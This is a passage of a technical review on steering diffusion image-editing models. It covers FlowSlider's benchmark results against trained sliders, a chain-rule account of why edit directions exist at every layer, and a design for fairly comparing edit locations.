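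Endo and colleagues tested strengths from 1 to 5 on 250 pictures, with edits such as changing the season, ageing a face or adding rust. The table also includes two sliders that need training, Kontinuous Kontext and SliderEdit, and a version that multiplies the whole velocity difference by s. The first two columns are directional CLIP similarity and DreamSim distance. The third is the share of increases in strength that lowered neither the match to the target prompt nor the distance from the source. The last is the largest detour in a series of pictures, where 0.01 means going through a middle picture is 1 percent longer than going directly.

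| Method | Match of the changes | Change to picture | Steps in order | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSlider, Flux | 0.400 | 0.090 | 83% | 0.01 |
| FlowSlider, Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.436 | 0.137 | 74% | 0.04 |
| SliderEdit | 0.457 | 0.337 | 39% | 0.27 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | 0.358 | 0.179 | 59% | 0.85 |
| Whole difference scaled, Flux | 0.255 | 0.423 | 37% | 0.31 |

The comparison with scaling the whole difference is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in how they treat the fidelity term. It shows that smooth edits with few side effects don't require access to any internal layer. The tests start at s = 1, so they measure how well the method exaggerates a complete edit and leave partial edits untested.

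Endo and colleagues attribute the stability to the angle between the two terms, which is usually close to 90 degrees. The angle alone is weak evidence that the model separates content from fidelity, because two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The method works less well at high and negative strengths. When the edit turned a shiny compass rusty, the picture began to break down above s = 4. When it replaced a rabbit with a cat, the change was complete at s = 1, and higher strengths only distorted the colours. Negative strengths can reverse an edit, for example by making a neutral face more serious when the prompts describe a smile. Endo and colleagues show this for four edits and report that it is less stable than editing with positive strengths, especially when the prompts have no clear opposite.

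Like FluxSpace, FlowSlider uses the same prompts for different pictures but computes a new vector for each picture and step, so it doesn't test homogeneity.

### Why does one vector work on many images?

The denoiser's function explains why so many places allow edits. In a plain DiT, let X be the residual stream after some block. Everything the network knows about x_t passes through X, so by the chain rule

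∂ε/∂x_t = (∂ε/∂X) · (∂X/∂x_t)

If adding a small vector v to the noisy image x_t changes the predicted noise in a useful way, adding (∂X/∂x_t)·v to the stream X makes the same change. Every block boundary therefore has an equivalent edit for that image. In a U-Net, an exact equivalent at the bottleneck would also have to change the skip-connection activations.

But ∂X/∂x_t depends on the picture, so the equivalent edits for two pictures may not be the same vector. Whether they are the same depends on how the network stores its information, which can differ even between networks that compute the same function. Suppose one layer stores two numbers, a for the amount of smile and b for age. Adding (1, 0) increases the smile by 1 in every picture. Another network could store (a·b, b) at that layer and divide the first number by the second in the next layer to recover a. The two networks produce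 identical pictures as long as b isn't zero, but in the second network adding (1, 0) increases the smile by 1/b, which is only 0.25 when b = 4. To increase the smile by the same amount in every picture, the edit vector has to be rescaled for each one, and with a more complicated code its direction would have to change too.

Whether a fixed vector at the bottleneck works across images therefore depends on how the network represents images there, unless the data make the task easy. Aligned faces do make it easy, and LOCO Edit's success at the input shows that a shared direction for them needs no special layer. Nearly all the early h-space results come from aligned faces, so they are weaker evidence about the bottleneck.

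Alignment doesn't explain everything, even with faces. Haas and colleagues found a smile direction much more easily in h-space than in the starting noise, although the faces were equally well aligned in both cases. The noise level may explain part of this gap, because LOCO Edit works at timesteps where the picture is already partly visible. In Stable Diffusion, people can appear anywhere in the frame, so a fixed array of pixel changes is unlikely to change gender across dozens of professions, but Li, Shen and colleagues did this with one bottleneck vector.

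### A fair comparison of places

Testing whether some layer is special would require editing one model at its noisy input, after each block, at its attention outputs and at its final prediction. The pictures, prompts, starting noise, sampler and edited timesteps would have to stay the same throughout. Asyrp's asymmetric update strengthens edits, so the experimenter would have to use it at every location or at none, and do the same with masks.

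The method of finding directions also has to stay the same. Meral and colleagues found that an average difference and a fitted vector can give very different results at a single layer, so the experiment should try both in each place. It should also control for how many numbers each direction contains and whether all positions share one vector.

Activations have different scales in different places, so vectors of equal length wouldn't produce equally strong edits. The experimenter should adjust each edit's strength until the attribute changes by the same amount, then compare the damage to the rest of the picture. Each place also needs its own random control vector, with the same length as the edit vector and the same spread as real activations there.

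Finally, the comparison should test two kinds of edit at the noisy input and at each layer: one tailored to each picture, and one fixed vector applied to new pictures in which the subject's position varies. The tailored edits would show whether editing works there at all, and the drop in performance from tailored to fixed edits would measure homogeneity. If shared directions come only from the data and the denoiser's function, that drop should be about as large at every layer as at the noisy input. If it is much smaller at one layer, that layer represents the attribute in a way that the others don't.
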